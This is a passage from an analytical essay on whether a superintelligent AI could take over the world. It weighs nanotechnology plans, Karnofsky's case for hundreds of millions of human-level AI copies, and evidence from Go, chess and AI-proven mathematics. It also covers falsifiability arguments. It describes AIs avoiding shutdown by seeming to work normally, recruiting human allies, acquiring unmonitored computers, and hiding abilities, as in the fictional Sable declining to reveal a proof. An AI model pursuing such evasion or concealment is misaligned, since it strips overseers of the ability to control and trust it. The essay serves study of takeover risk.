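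Doubt about whether the plan is feasible lowers the bound without removing it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI could build the machines in time, and that the machines would certainly succeed if it built them. She should then give the AI at least a 5% chance of success. That would be alarming, but it is far below Yudkowsky's confidence.

In the comments on titotal's post, Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave the usual reply that the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess is "very little evidence" about what a million superintelligences could invent in a year. He argues that people in the nineteenth century could not have said how to build most twentieth-century inventions, but could have predicted many of them, including heavier-than-air flight.

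Kokotajlo and titotal are both at least 95% confident that self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria are possible in some material. But Kokotajlo puts the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at 80%, while titotal puts it at 10% or less. They also disagree about what superintelligences could achieve in practice. Kokotajlo imagines a million of them working together, with an obedient human nation to do their laboratory work, but titotal doubts that so many would exist or cooperate and thinks some of the humans would surely tip somebody off.

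Kokotajlo puts the chance of a very powerful nanofactory of some kind at about 50% and the chance of a diamondoid one at about 5%, though he admits that these are wild guesses. Leaving the material open, as the reply does, makes his prediction ten times as likely, but it also leaves no design for a physicist to examine. A nanofactory made of an unidentified material is not currently a human-findable plan.

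His analogy with flight somewhat supports the idea that another route exists. Birds had already shown that heavy things can fly, and bacteria show that tiny self-replicating machines can exist. But the analogy only concerns what is possible in general, and people who reasoned this way were often wrong about particular inventions. titotal replied that for every great technology that worked, a hundred promising ideas proved too expensive, impractical or unworkable.

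The appeal of the lower-bound argument was that people could check a plan they understood and draw a conclusion about a mind they didn't. If the plan fails and its defenders say that a superintelligence would find another, their conclusion rests on their confidence in the superintelligence, which is what the sceptic doubted in the first place. They may have good grounds for that confidence, but the plan isn't one of them. (Whether anyone could ever refute a claim about unspecified plans is a separate, logical question.)

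### Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

Defenders can also respond by assuming less. Holden Karnofsky does this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He briefly sets out the usual case, in which a superintelligence invents overpowering technology, but argues that the danger doesn't depend on it, because AIs with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

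His argument depends on the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Developers train a model once, using an enormous amount of computing power, and each copy then needs comparatively little to run. When training ends, the computers are free for other work, so

number of copies for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing needed to run one copy for a year.

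Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036. He concludes that its makers could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each, so Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions of them.

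Karnofsky's starting figure is very uncertain. If each copy needs ten times as much computing power as he assumes, there will be a tenth as many. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 are equivalent to 15 million people, at most a twentieth of Karnofsky's estimate. That many skilled workers would still be a formidable organisation, but they would not rival humanity by numbers alone.

Karnofsky's argument has a great advantage over the nanotechnology example because people know what human abilities can do. Groups of humans have already run businesses, broken into computers, recruited allies and overthrown governments, so the argument doesn't require guessing whether a mind could solve an unsolved problem in chemistry. An author can also imagine the strategies of such AIs step by step. The AIs resemble Vinge's weakly superhuman minds, but they have an advantage in numbers as well as speed.

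Karnofsky does suggest ways the AIs might avoid a shutdown and gather strength, mostly by finding human allies or seeming to work normally. He offers these as speculative examples and doesn't want his case to depend on any one of them, so he too relies partly on plans he hasn't specified. But he is extrapolating from what large numbers of capable people have done, which is a firmer basis than speculation about what an unknown kind of mind might invent.

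If Karnofsky is right, his argument also sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. A superintelligence with the same computers and the ability to run obedient human-level AIs could use his method if it found nothing better.

He still assumes that the AI is "human-level", meaning that it can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. This rules out uneven abilities that could spoil a plan. He also leaves motive aside, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. Millions of copies of one AI might find it easy to agree, but they would share its blind spots, so a trick that exposed one could expose them all.

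The AIs must also survive long enough to use their numbers. They would start out on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for them, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way round it. If people noticed the threat early, they could stop most of the AIs by shutting down the largest data centres. If they noticed only later, some AIs might already be running on computers nobody knew about, or have allies willing to protect them.

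Coordination among the AIs matters most, because a large number of AIs helps whichever side they are on. Karnofsky answers the idea that rival AIs would keep each other in check by saying that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This is true if nearly all the AIs are on one side. If half of 300 million AIs stayed loyal to their owners, the 150 million rebels would face an equal number of AIs with the same abilities, as well as eight billion people, who own the power stations.

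## What superhuman play and AI mathematics show

Nobody has seen a superintelligence carry out a plan, but in narrower fields machines have done things no human could. Computers have outplayed the best humans at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics. For each case, we can ask whether human experts could have written down the key idea beforehand, and whether they could understand it once they saw it.

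### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals had learned not to play so early. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Part of AlphaGo had learned from human games, so it could estimate how likely a human was to play each move. According to Cade Metz's *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016), AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000.

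That is much lower than chance. With 36 stones played, about 325 points were empty, so a random choice among them would have landed on move 37 about thirty times as often as AlphaGo predicted a human player would choose it. Good players did more than overlook the move, because their training steered them away from it, much as an engineer's training rules out most arrangements of transistors.

Any beginner could have listed move 37 among the 325 possible moves before it was played, but hardly any expert would have picked it. It was easier to understand afterwards. Fan Hui, the European champion, was puzzled at first but soon saw how the stone worked with the others, and called it beautiful.

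Two games later, Lee played a 78th move that AlphaGo had also rated a one-in-10,000 choice for a human, and won that game. So the figure measures how unusual a move is among human players, not whether a human could find it.

### What players learned from the machines

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals played markedly better after superhuman programs such as AlphaGo appeared. They also made more novel moves, meaning ones that did not appear in earlier games, and the quality of those moves improved.

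Some of this is probably memorisation, since a player who copies a program's opening will score well when a similar program grades the moves. But professionals had evidently been missing good moves for decades, even though they studied the game full time and its rules never changed. So the understatement claim is true for Go, where the best human plans were well short of the best available.

Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, for patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent strategic concepts. They kept a concept only if human games did not already account for it and a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions,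 and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study had four players and no control group, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The selection of concepts matters more here, because the researchers discarded every concept that the weaker program failed to learn. The experiment therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's ideas can be taught, but not what proportion.

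### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

Superhuman players can also have weaknesses that humans can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs. Its main strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

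Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. Professionals had been studying with such programs for years without finding the trick. Here too, a machine found the idea first and a person was able to learn it afterwards, but this time the idea helped the human side.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences. The first added examples of the trap to KataGo's training, the second trained it against a succession of new adversaries, and the third replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Newly trained adversaries still won 91% of their games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with variations on the same trap.

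This gives some hope that a superhuman strategist would have a similar weakness. But the researchers' adversary could practise for millions of games against an opponent that never learned from its losses. An AI's developers could also run as many tests as they liked on a copy of it, but a superintelligence might recognise the tests, or learn of the weakness and correct it. The finding is also a concern for anyone who plans to use AI systems as guards, since they could have weaknesses too.

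### Experts misjudged what was possible in both directions

A Go program's superiority shows in its results. In mathematics we can sometimes learn exactly how much room there was above human skill.

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes only about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that people had lowered the best known value to about 2.371 by 2024 and that many researchers expected the true answer to be 2. An OpenAI model proved in October 2026 that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

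Specialists understood the October proof quickly. Within three weeks, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) had explained it, extended it to other number systems and shown that its ingredients could not give an exponent below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) followed five days later. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave a self-contained version that replaces the abstract part of OpenAI's argument with an explicit construction.

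The proof, as explained in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026), relies on a result from 1981, a variant of an idea from 1990, and the AI's new way of connecting the problem to the multiplication of polynomials. Human experts could plausibly have found this proof, and they had decades to do so.

The November proof is 111 pages long and harder to follow. It works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, it could repeatedly shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had doubted his colleagues' "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. But in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the value shocked him less than the existence of any proof that the exponent is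 above 2. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

Even people who publish such a proof can miss what is in it. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians found a second major result among the steps that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. The result is a lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for repeats. The formal version of the proof covered only the paper's own networks, so *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by the group Go Check Yourself, formally linked them to ordinary circuits. Someone who saw every step of a superintelligence's plan could similarly fail to notice the important one.

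The value 9/4 shows that more intelligence cannot always find something better. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the work about fivefold. Lowering it to 2 would have cut the work another 32-fold, but that is impossible. The AI beat the human record and also proved that less improvement was possible than many experts had hoped.

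Experts erred the other way on the multiplication of whole numbers. The best known method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took a number of steps proportional to n log n, and most specialists believed that no method could be faster. OpenAI's October release contained an algorithm that does slightly better. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" but plausible, though he had not checked most of the details. Harvey helped to discover the n log n method, so few people were better placed to foresee the improvement. He says he needed extensive discussions with an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, to understand it.

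Specialists therefore can't reliably say how far a superhuman mind could surpass them, even on a precisely defined problem they have studied for decades. But not all of their errors favour the storytellers.

### Proofs that people can follow and proofs they can't yet

Experts easily absorbed several other results from the same autumn. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a startup's research system found a proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson, who had posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have worked through the proof and understood it. The people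 who cared most about the problem could understand the argument even though they had not found it themselves.

Sometimes experts had already described the strategy behind an AI-assisted result. On 20 November the mathematician Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, in order of how well people had "digested" them. The first two show that equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One already had a human-readable proof. The other, on the Navier–Stokes equations, needed more work, but it used one of the strategies that specialists had expected to succeed: find an approximate solution by computer, then prove that a true solution lies close to it. In September, Tao (2026) had described an earlier result of this kind as an extension of two human researchers' approach,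 and one of the result's authors had explained the key ideas to him over the phone.

The last item on the list was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would determine how closely the prime numbers keep to their expected distribution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. He released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows logically from the ones before. The code was about 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, but nobody could yet explain it. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

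The idea behind the proof came partly from Alpöge, who had wanted to adapt an older argument about a simpler relative of the hypothesis and steered Claude towards the right setting. The older argument depends on a quantity that has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Ideas from a simpler case led the two of them to consider imitating this quantity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of symmetrical function into another. Claude then suggested making the number of links grow with the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. In his announcement, which McBurnett quotes, he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

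Much of the proof's 17 million lines was clutter, so its length is a poor measure of how alien it is. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge later called the written version's supposed 250,000 pages a joke and put the true length at about 60,000 pages, most of it probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

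People understood the outline within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. The estimate is still the obstacle. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also leaves one crucial bound unproved. These gaps show that people can be certain that a machine-made argument is right before any of them can explain why. They don't show that the estimate is beyond human understanding, because two weeks is very little time for a result of this size.

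Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the fluid results, had already written of "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in September, during the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Buckmaster was not writing about the Riemann proof, but his comparison suits it better. Move 37 was a single strange idea that experts soon appreciated, whereas here people know that the machine succeeded and are still working out how.

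The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that this one has not. That is reasonable to want from mathematics, but a strategy can succeed without giving its victims any insight.

A readable argument may not be the right one, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof. They found that the accompanying formal proof, which a computer had checked, did not correspond to the written proof that people were reading. An AI that explained its strategy to people could mislead them in the same way, even unintentionally.

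### A mundane answer that people missed

Some American cryptography standards depend on numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them so it could secretly break the codes. An NSA employee's recollection suggested that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people searching for their origin followed that lead.

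The recollection was wrong. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes how a Claude model found the real source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result, as he explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

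Any competent programmer could have written this idea down in advance, since seeding a random number generator from the clock is common practice. The answer is easy to check once someone names the generator and the time. People missed it because they were looking elsewhere. So the fact that no human has thought of a plan is weak evidence that no human could have. A superintelligence's plan might surprise people by being dull, and authors are unlikely to write a dull plan because it makes a poor story.

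### Sable's hidden proof and Claude's public one

One detail of the Sable story now has a real counterpart. In a passage that AI in Context quotes, Sable solves a few of the mathematical problems its makers have set but chooses not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it could, because doing so "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

In reality, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an unreleased version of Claude had attempted the hypothesis and failed. The attempt did make progress on a related problem, raising the proportion of the relevant points known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". Three months later Alpöge and Claude had solved it, and the proof was public for anyone to check.

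The comparison slightly favours the storytellers on one point, because an ability that may have looked like exaggeration when the book came out in 2025 was real by the end of 2026. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would hide its abilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that the first AI able to prove the hypothesis would keep quiet, so the public proof doesn't refute them. Claude was also watched more closely than Sable, which thinks unobserved in a language its makers can't read. Claude spent months working with an expert who followed the argument and would have noticed some kinds of evasion.

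An AI with hostile aims might publish a proof anyway, since impressive work earns trust and more computing power. Suppose a reader thought there was a 10% chance that Claude had such aims, and that a hostile Claude would have revealed the proof half the time while a harmless one would always have revealed it. After seeing the proof, the reader should lower the 10% to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.3%.

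If a hostile Claude would have revealed the proof 90% of the time, the figure falls only to about 9.1%. These inputs are invented, but the result depends almost entirely on how a hostile AI would behave, which is what is in dispute.

People also can't tell from the number of published proofs how often AIs hide proofs, because if an AI found a proof and concealed it, its makers would record a failed attempt. This is no reason to suspect that Claude concealed anything in August.

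### What carries over to strategy against people

The cases so far support the prediction claim quite well. In Go, chess and mathematics, machines produced winning ideas that leading experts had not written down. But experts could usually follow these ideas afterwards, sometimes within hours and often within weeks. The main exception is only two weeks old. If the same held for strategy, a takeover plan would more often resemble the stream than the air conditioner.

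Strategy against people may be different, because these fields have fixed rules, which made it unusually easy for a machine to become superhuman. Lee Sedol could not change the rules of Go when he was losing, and the prime numbers Claude studied did not change in response. People who feel threatened can pass laws, disconnect computers or stop trusting messages. An AI can also break the rules people expected it to follow, so the lack of fixed rules doesn't clearly help either side, but it does make skill in a game with fixed rules a poor guide to skill against people.

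Answers in these fields are also easy to check. A mathematical AI can produce a thousand bad proofs, use Lean to reject them, and keep the one that works. AI proofs have been less reliable where nobody has run such a check. Maier notes that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. No program can check a plot against people in this way, and an AI that tried out a thousand bad plots would get caught. Games are also easy to practise. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, but an AI can't rehearse a takeover even once without risking discovery. It could practise on simulated people if it had simulations good enough to trust.

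Mathematics also has no opponent working against the solver. Go does, and KataGo's defeats show that a superhuman player can lose when its opponent adapts and it doesn't. A superintelligence would presumably adapt too, so these defeats don't show that people would beat one. But they do show that a record of beating everyone who plays normally is weak evidence of how a player will do against an opponent who has searched for a weakness.

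Some parts of a takeover would be more like mathematics than others. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, and an AI could practise on its own copy of the software without alerting anyone. Winning a government's trust over several years has neither advantage. The evidence from games and proofs therefore gives more reason to expect superhuman surprises in a plan's technical steps than in its political ones. A plan that needs both could still fail at the political steps.

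## Whether refuting every proposed plan could refute the claim

When a critic shows that a takeover plan would fail at its political steps, the usual reply is that a superintelligence would use a different plan.

1. A defender of the takeover claim describes a plan.
2. A critic finds a step that would fail.
3. The defender replies that a superintelligence would notice the problem too and do something else.
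4. The critic asks what else it would do.
5. The defender either describes another plan, which sends them both back to step 2, or says that no human could know.

The nanotechnology dispute followed this pattern. S.K., a LessWrong user, argues similarly in a point-by-point defense of Yudkowsky and Soares's book against a hostile essay. S.K. explains that three chapters explore how a superintelligence might defeat humanity, then adds, "Or choose any other strategy", and gives *AI 2027* as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably agree, since they call Sable's route an arbitrary choice. But if the route is arbitrary, a critic who found a fatal flaw in the Sable story would barely weaken their claim.

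Step 3 is often reasonable. A burglar who finds the front door locked will try the windows, so a householder who has checked only the front door shouldn't feel safe. But a house has a limited number of doors and windows, so the householder can check them all and then stop worrying. Critics can't do the same, because nobody can list all the ways an AI might take control.

### "Some plan would work" and "no plan would work"

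In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper explained why no number of failed searches can refute an existential claim, which is a claim that at least one thing of some kind exists, such as "there is a white raven". He called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. One white raven would verify the example, but no number of black ravens would falsify it, because there might be a white one where nobody has looked. One white raven would falsify the denial, "there are no white ravens", but no number of black ones could verify it.

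"Some plan would work" is an existential claim. One successful takeover would verify it, but no list of failed plans can falsify it, because a plan that nobody has listed might work.

Popper later gave an extreme example that also involves a recipe. Someone claims that some sequence of Latin verses will make the Devil appear if recited in the right way at the right time and place. Reciting some verses without the Devil appearing does not refute the claim, because those may have been the wrong verses.

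Other existential claims have turned out to be true, such as "Some AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis." Claude's failed attempt in August 2026 didn't refute that claim, and the proof in November verified it. So a critic who shows that the takeover claim is unfalsifiable has not shown that it is false. Popper used falsifiability to separate scientific claims from other claims, not true ones from false ones. But the critic has shown that defenders deserve no credit when their claim survives the refutation of a plan, since it would survive the refutation of any plan.

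A single successful plan would refute the claim that "no plan would work". Most sceptics say only that nobody has given them a good reason to believe in a working plan, and they can hold that view without proving that such a plan is impossible.

There are two ways to refute an existential claim. One is to check every case, which is possible if the list is short. In noughts and crosses, a person can check every line of play and show that no plan wins against correct defence. The other is to find a general result that covers all the cases at once. Physicists reject designs for perpetual motion machines without studying each one, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. The proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 refuted the claim that some method does better. No list of failed methods could have refuted it. Such a list can also mislead, as specialists found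 when an AI beat the n log n method for multiplying whole numbers.

Nobody has a comparable theorem about taking over the world. The closest substitute would be to find a step that every plan needs and that people can block. In most takeover stories the AI has to obtain computers that nobody monitors, so reliably preventing this would defeat many plans at once, including some that nobody has thought of. A defender of the claim could still suggest that another plan avoids the step, but would then have to explain how an AI could take control while people watched everything it did.

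The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a different kind of claim. It would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. The test would need a deadline, because the AI might wait decades before acting. The title is therefore falsifiable, but only by an experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to run, and if they are right, nobody would be left to record the result. Survival wouldn't falsify the claim that some plan would work, however, since the AI might never have tried one.

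### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the hostile essay that S.K. answers, is the fullest statement of the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares hold a theory that fits any evidence. The three have a stake in the matter because they founded Mechanize, and they write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world.

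Barnett and colleagues mainly criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that current training methods give AIs preferences very different from human ones. They complain that the chapter defending this theory offers a fictional dialogue and vignettes but almost no experimental evidence. They want testable predictions about the AIs that come before superintelligence, and they call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They also compare the book's method to theology.

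Much of the essay has no bearing on strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, as signs of alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors answer that these are human vices. They may be right, but an AI with human vices could be a good strategist or a bad one. They also object to the idea that a friendly manner reveals little about an AI's real motives. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everyone. This objection concerns the colleague's intentions and doesn't address whether the colleague could carry out such a plan undetected.

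Three of their points do carry over.

- **Predictions about weaker AIs.** Anyone who understands strategy well enough to be sure that a superintelligence would win should be able to say something about how well less capable AIs will do.
- **Explanations after the fact.** Barnett and his co-authors write that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, but have always found their theory compatible with the new evidence. A defender who replaces each failed plan with another does something similar.
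- **Intermediate stages.** Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off, but it can't take over the world. If AIs pass through a similar stage, people will be able to watch how they use their power before any of them can win outright.

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the last point. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but need those ideas to work afterward. The more suddenly AIs gain that ability, the less anyone could learn about a superintelligence's strategy from earlier AIs.

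S.K. adds that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, and that an AI that knew this would be unlikely to try. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the absence of attempts as proof of good intentions. But it also means we can't judge from the absence of attempts whether one would succeed, so we need other evidence.

Some defenders reject the demand for experiments altogether. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. The commenter calls it silly to answer a logical argument by pointing out that nobody has done an experiment. This is true of some steps. For example, logic is enough to show that the best plan in a set is at least as good as the best plan in any of its subsets. But logic alone can't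 show whether an AI could carry out a particular plan, because that depends on facts about the world.

People who predict from experience need a theory too. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* contains a parable about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme's spokesman says that past investors got back 144% in two years, and that this proves the next ones will too. An epistemologist replies that past and future payments are different, and that the spokesman relies on an unstated theory connecting them. Similarly, anyone who expects a superintelligence to fail because today's AIs couldn't take over assumes that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

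### Whether the charge applies equally to both sides

Barnett had made a similar complaint in a comment on the communications strategy that MIRI published in May 2024. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before a disaster, so their theories appeared unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo replied that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, and then the rival is equally unfalsifiable. If pessimists and optimists expect the same events until it is too late to act, he argued, that is unfortunate for everyone, but it gives nobody a reason to side with the optimists.

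Kokotajlo had already written "Falsifiability is symmetric" in the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a LessWrong post. There he compared the debate to one in which someone predicts that a fire will grow, that the room will get hotter and that the dog inside will die. If the fire grows, this refutes people who said it would go out, but not people who agreed it would grow and expect the dog to survive. Kokotajlo thinks that those who worry about AI have done well against the first kind of opponent. About a decade earlier, he says, they were predicting that human-level AI would arrive within their lifetimes, that AI research would not slump again, and that AIs would be agents instead of mere tools.

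A commenter on MIRI's post replied that falsifiability isn't symmetric, using the theories that Jesus will come again and that he will not. If he came tomorrow, the second theory would be refuted, but if he didn't, neither would be. This is Popper's distinction, and it also applies to "some plan would work" and "no plan would work". Kokotajlo instead asks whether the two sides expect to see different things in a given period. If they don't, nothing they see in that period can favour either side, whatever the logical form of their claims.

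So the symmetry reply works against the inference "unfalsifiable, therefore false", but it doesn't show that the two sides are equally well supported. Barnett has another reason for doubt, since he thinks the record of past technologies justifies starting from a low probability of disaster.

The reply also doesn't excuse people who claim to know a great deal. 1a3orn, the commenter Kokotajlo was answering on the earlier post, points out that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also say where in the sky the asteroid will appear beforehand. 1a3orn argues that if MIRI understands intelligence well enough to be nearly certain about the end, it should also be able to make some unusual predictions about what comes before. The predictions Kokotajlo lists don't meet this demand very well, because people outside MIRI, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had made several of them too.

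Defenders sometimes respond that end points can be easier to predict than the stages before them. One of their examples is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it is still intact after an hour is 0.5^60, or about one in a billion billion. That is correct, but physicists trust the figure because the same theory has passed many tests over shorter periods. It implies, for example, that about half of any million such atoms will decay in the first minute. A theory of superhuman strategy could likewise leave the details of a takeover open and still make predictions that people could check earlier.

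### Nielsen's dilemma

Sceptics want to see a detailed path to disaster, but the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks giving them one is fundamentally difficult. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he describes a "persuasion paradox": any path people can now describe in detail "doesn't require superhuman intelligence to discover", so a sceptic can ask what superintelligence has to do with it. If only a superintelligence could find the path, the people warning about it can't describe it, and the sceptic has nothing to examine. Nielsen had discussed the subject earlier in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023).

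Nielsen contrasts this with the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein could make detailed claims to President Roosevelt about which materials would undergo fission and how a chain reaction would cause an explosion, because people had already found a way to make such a bomb.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a person can think of a plan that no person could carry out, such as one in which a single mind holds ten thousand conversations at once and never forgets what it has told anyone. Many people have wanted to rule the world and none has succeeded. That is good evidence against plans that a group of humans could carry out, but much weaker evidence against plans that need millions of tireless copies of one mind.

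The lower-bound reading avoids the dilemma by accepting its first half. On this reading, a person could find the story's plan, and the claim is only that a superintelligence could do at least as well. A critic can refute this claim by showing that the plan would fail. But the reading avoids the charge of unfalsifiability only while its defenders stand by a particular plan. It also does not support the idea that a superintelligence would have *better* plans than people do, which was the reason for the caveat.

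Nielsen describes two other paradoxes that make the record of failed plans hard to interpret. One is that a strong enough argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. If an author publishes a plan and a company then closes the security hole it relied on, the plan no longer works, but it might have worked if nobody had published it. The other is that people who think of a convincing path to extinction are often reluctant to share it. The published plans may therefore be worse than the best ones people have thought of, so a critic could refute every published plan without refuting the best ones.

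Nielsen goes through a debate of this kind in *ASI existential risk* (2025), using a scenario in which a superintelligence helps a person with destructive aims. He considers several objections, including that developers would train the AI to refuse, that the technology might be impossible, and that hardly anybody wants such an outcome. He keeps to this scenario throughout and answers each objection with evidence about it, so readers can see which ones he has answered well. He thinks the best objection is that institutions would respond to problems as they arose, as they usually have, and he concedes that this will work well in the short term.

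He also compares the present disagreement to one about climate change at the start of the twentieth century. The scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions could warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. A question that nobody can settle now may therefore become testable later. Nielsen warns, however, that superintelligence has a "wildcard factor" that the climate lacks, because it might do something decisive that people can't predict.

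### What ten failed attempts should do to a probability

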